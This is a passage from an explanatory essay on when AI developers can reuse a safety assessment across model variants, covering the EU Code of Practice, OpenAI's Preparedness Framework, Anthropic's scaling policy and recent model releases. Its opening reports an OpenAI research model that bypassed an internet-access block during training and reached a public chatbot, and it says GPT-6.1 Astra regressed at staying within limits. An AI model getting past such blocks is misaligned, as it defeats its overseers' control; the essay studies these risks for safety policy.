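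The case is easy to confuse with a September 20 incident involving an OpenAI research model that the company said wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. During training, that model bypassed a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the series, at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Sol and Astra shared a version number, but that doesn't show how much training they had in common. If both were trained with a grader that rewarded persistence too strongly, for example, the fault in Astra would have been a good reason to check Sol for it.

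On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* had reported that the company would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be a corrected version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's November list of models for Daybreak doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to paying ChatGPT users and developers on the same day, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public model rated High for speeding up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели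 GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

### When one assessment can cover two variants

If every small change required a full new assessment, developers would have less time to test the changes that matter. But if they reuse old assessments too freely, they may miss a new fault. Public rules and companies' own policies differ on when developers can reuse an assessment.

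The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The developer makes the comparison separately for each major risk. In outline, a new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
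- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that it could expect to raise the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk.

Under these conditions, Anthropic could plausibly rely on an assessment of Mythos 5 for Fable 5, which has the same weights and stricter safeguards. It couldn't rely on an assessment of Fable 5 for Mythos 5's cyber risk, because it removed the safeguards that kept that risk low. An upgrade with better hacking scores would also fail the conditions, whatever its safeguards.

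The conditions are less reliable for a model's tendencies than for its abilities. Benchmarks of dangerous abilities wouldn't have shown that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within limits. The third condition covers such a change only if the developer already knows about it, and OpenAI discovered this one by testing the new model. A developer therefore must test a variant's behaviour before it can justify skipping other tests.

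OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) applies to a new or updated deployment if it might plausibly reach a level of dangerous ability whose risks the company's existing safeguards report doesn't address. The size of the update matters less than whether it could cross a threshold. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many of the well-protected systems that society depends on. Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when "given only a high level desired goal".

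OpenAI can also extend an existing assessment. On September 29, it added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that runs all day has more chances to act without supervision than a chatbot that waits for questions, so its risks can differ even when both use the same model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment if a model was trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months of improvements in further training and other methods had accumulated. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for better training methods. These numerical triggers are easy to check, but a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour without coming near either of them.

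Anthropic relied more on judgement when it assessed Mythos 5.2. It gathered evidence that the new model was moderately more capable than the last one, then decided whether the increase crossed a threshold. thezvi calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and wants Anthropic to specify what results would have crossed the threshold for biological weapons. But he agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross it, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

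Thezvi disputes the decision on how much the model speeds up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making this work at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. But the estimate concerned a newer internal model, so he also had to argue that it applied to this one, on the grounds that the two are fairly close in ability.

### A random split for safety

A company that offers two models of similar quality may get some diversification without planning it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, but Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, so many customers could use either. If Astra had a fault that Sol lacked, it would affect only Astra's users, and they could switch to Sol. However, the two models may share much of their training, and therefore some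 of their faults, and an attacker can choose whichever model is weaker.

Companies assign users to variants at random in live comparisons to learn which variant works better before giving it to everyone. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, OpenAI's two September posts on Astra's safety and its help page for Daybreak describe no random split meant to spread safety risk. These are only four documents from two companies, so a developer may still have tried one. A developer might also have reason to keep such a split secret, since part of its value against attackers depends on them not knowing which variant they have.
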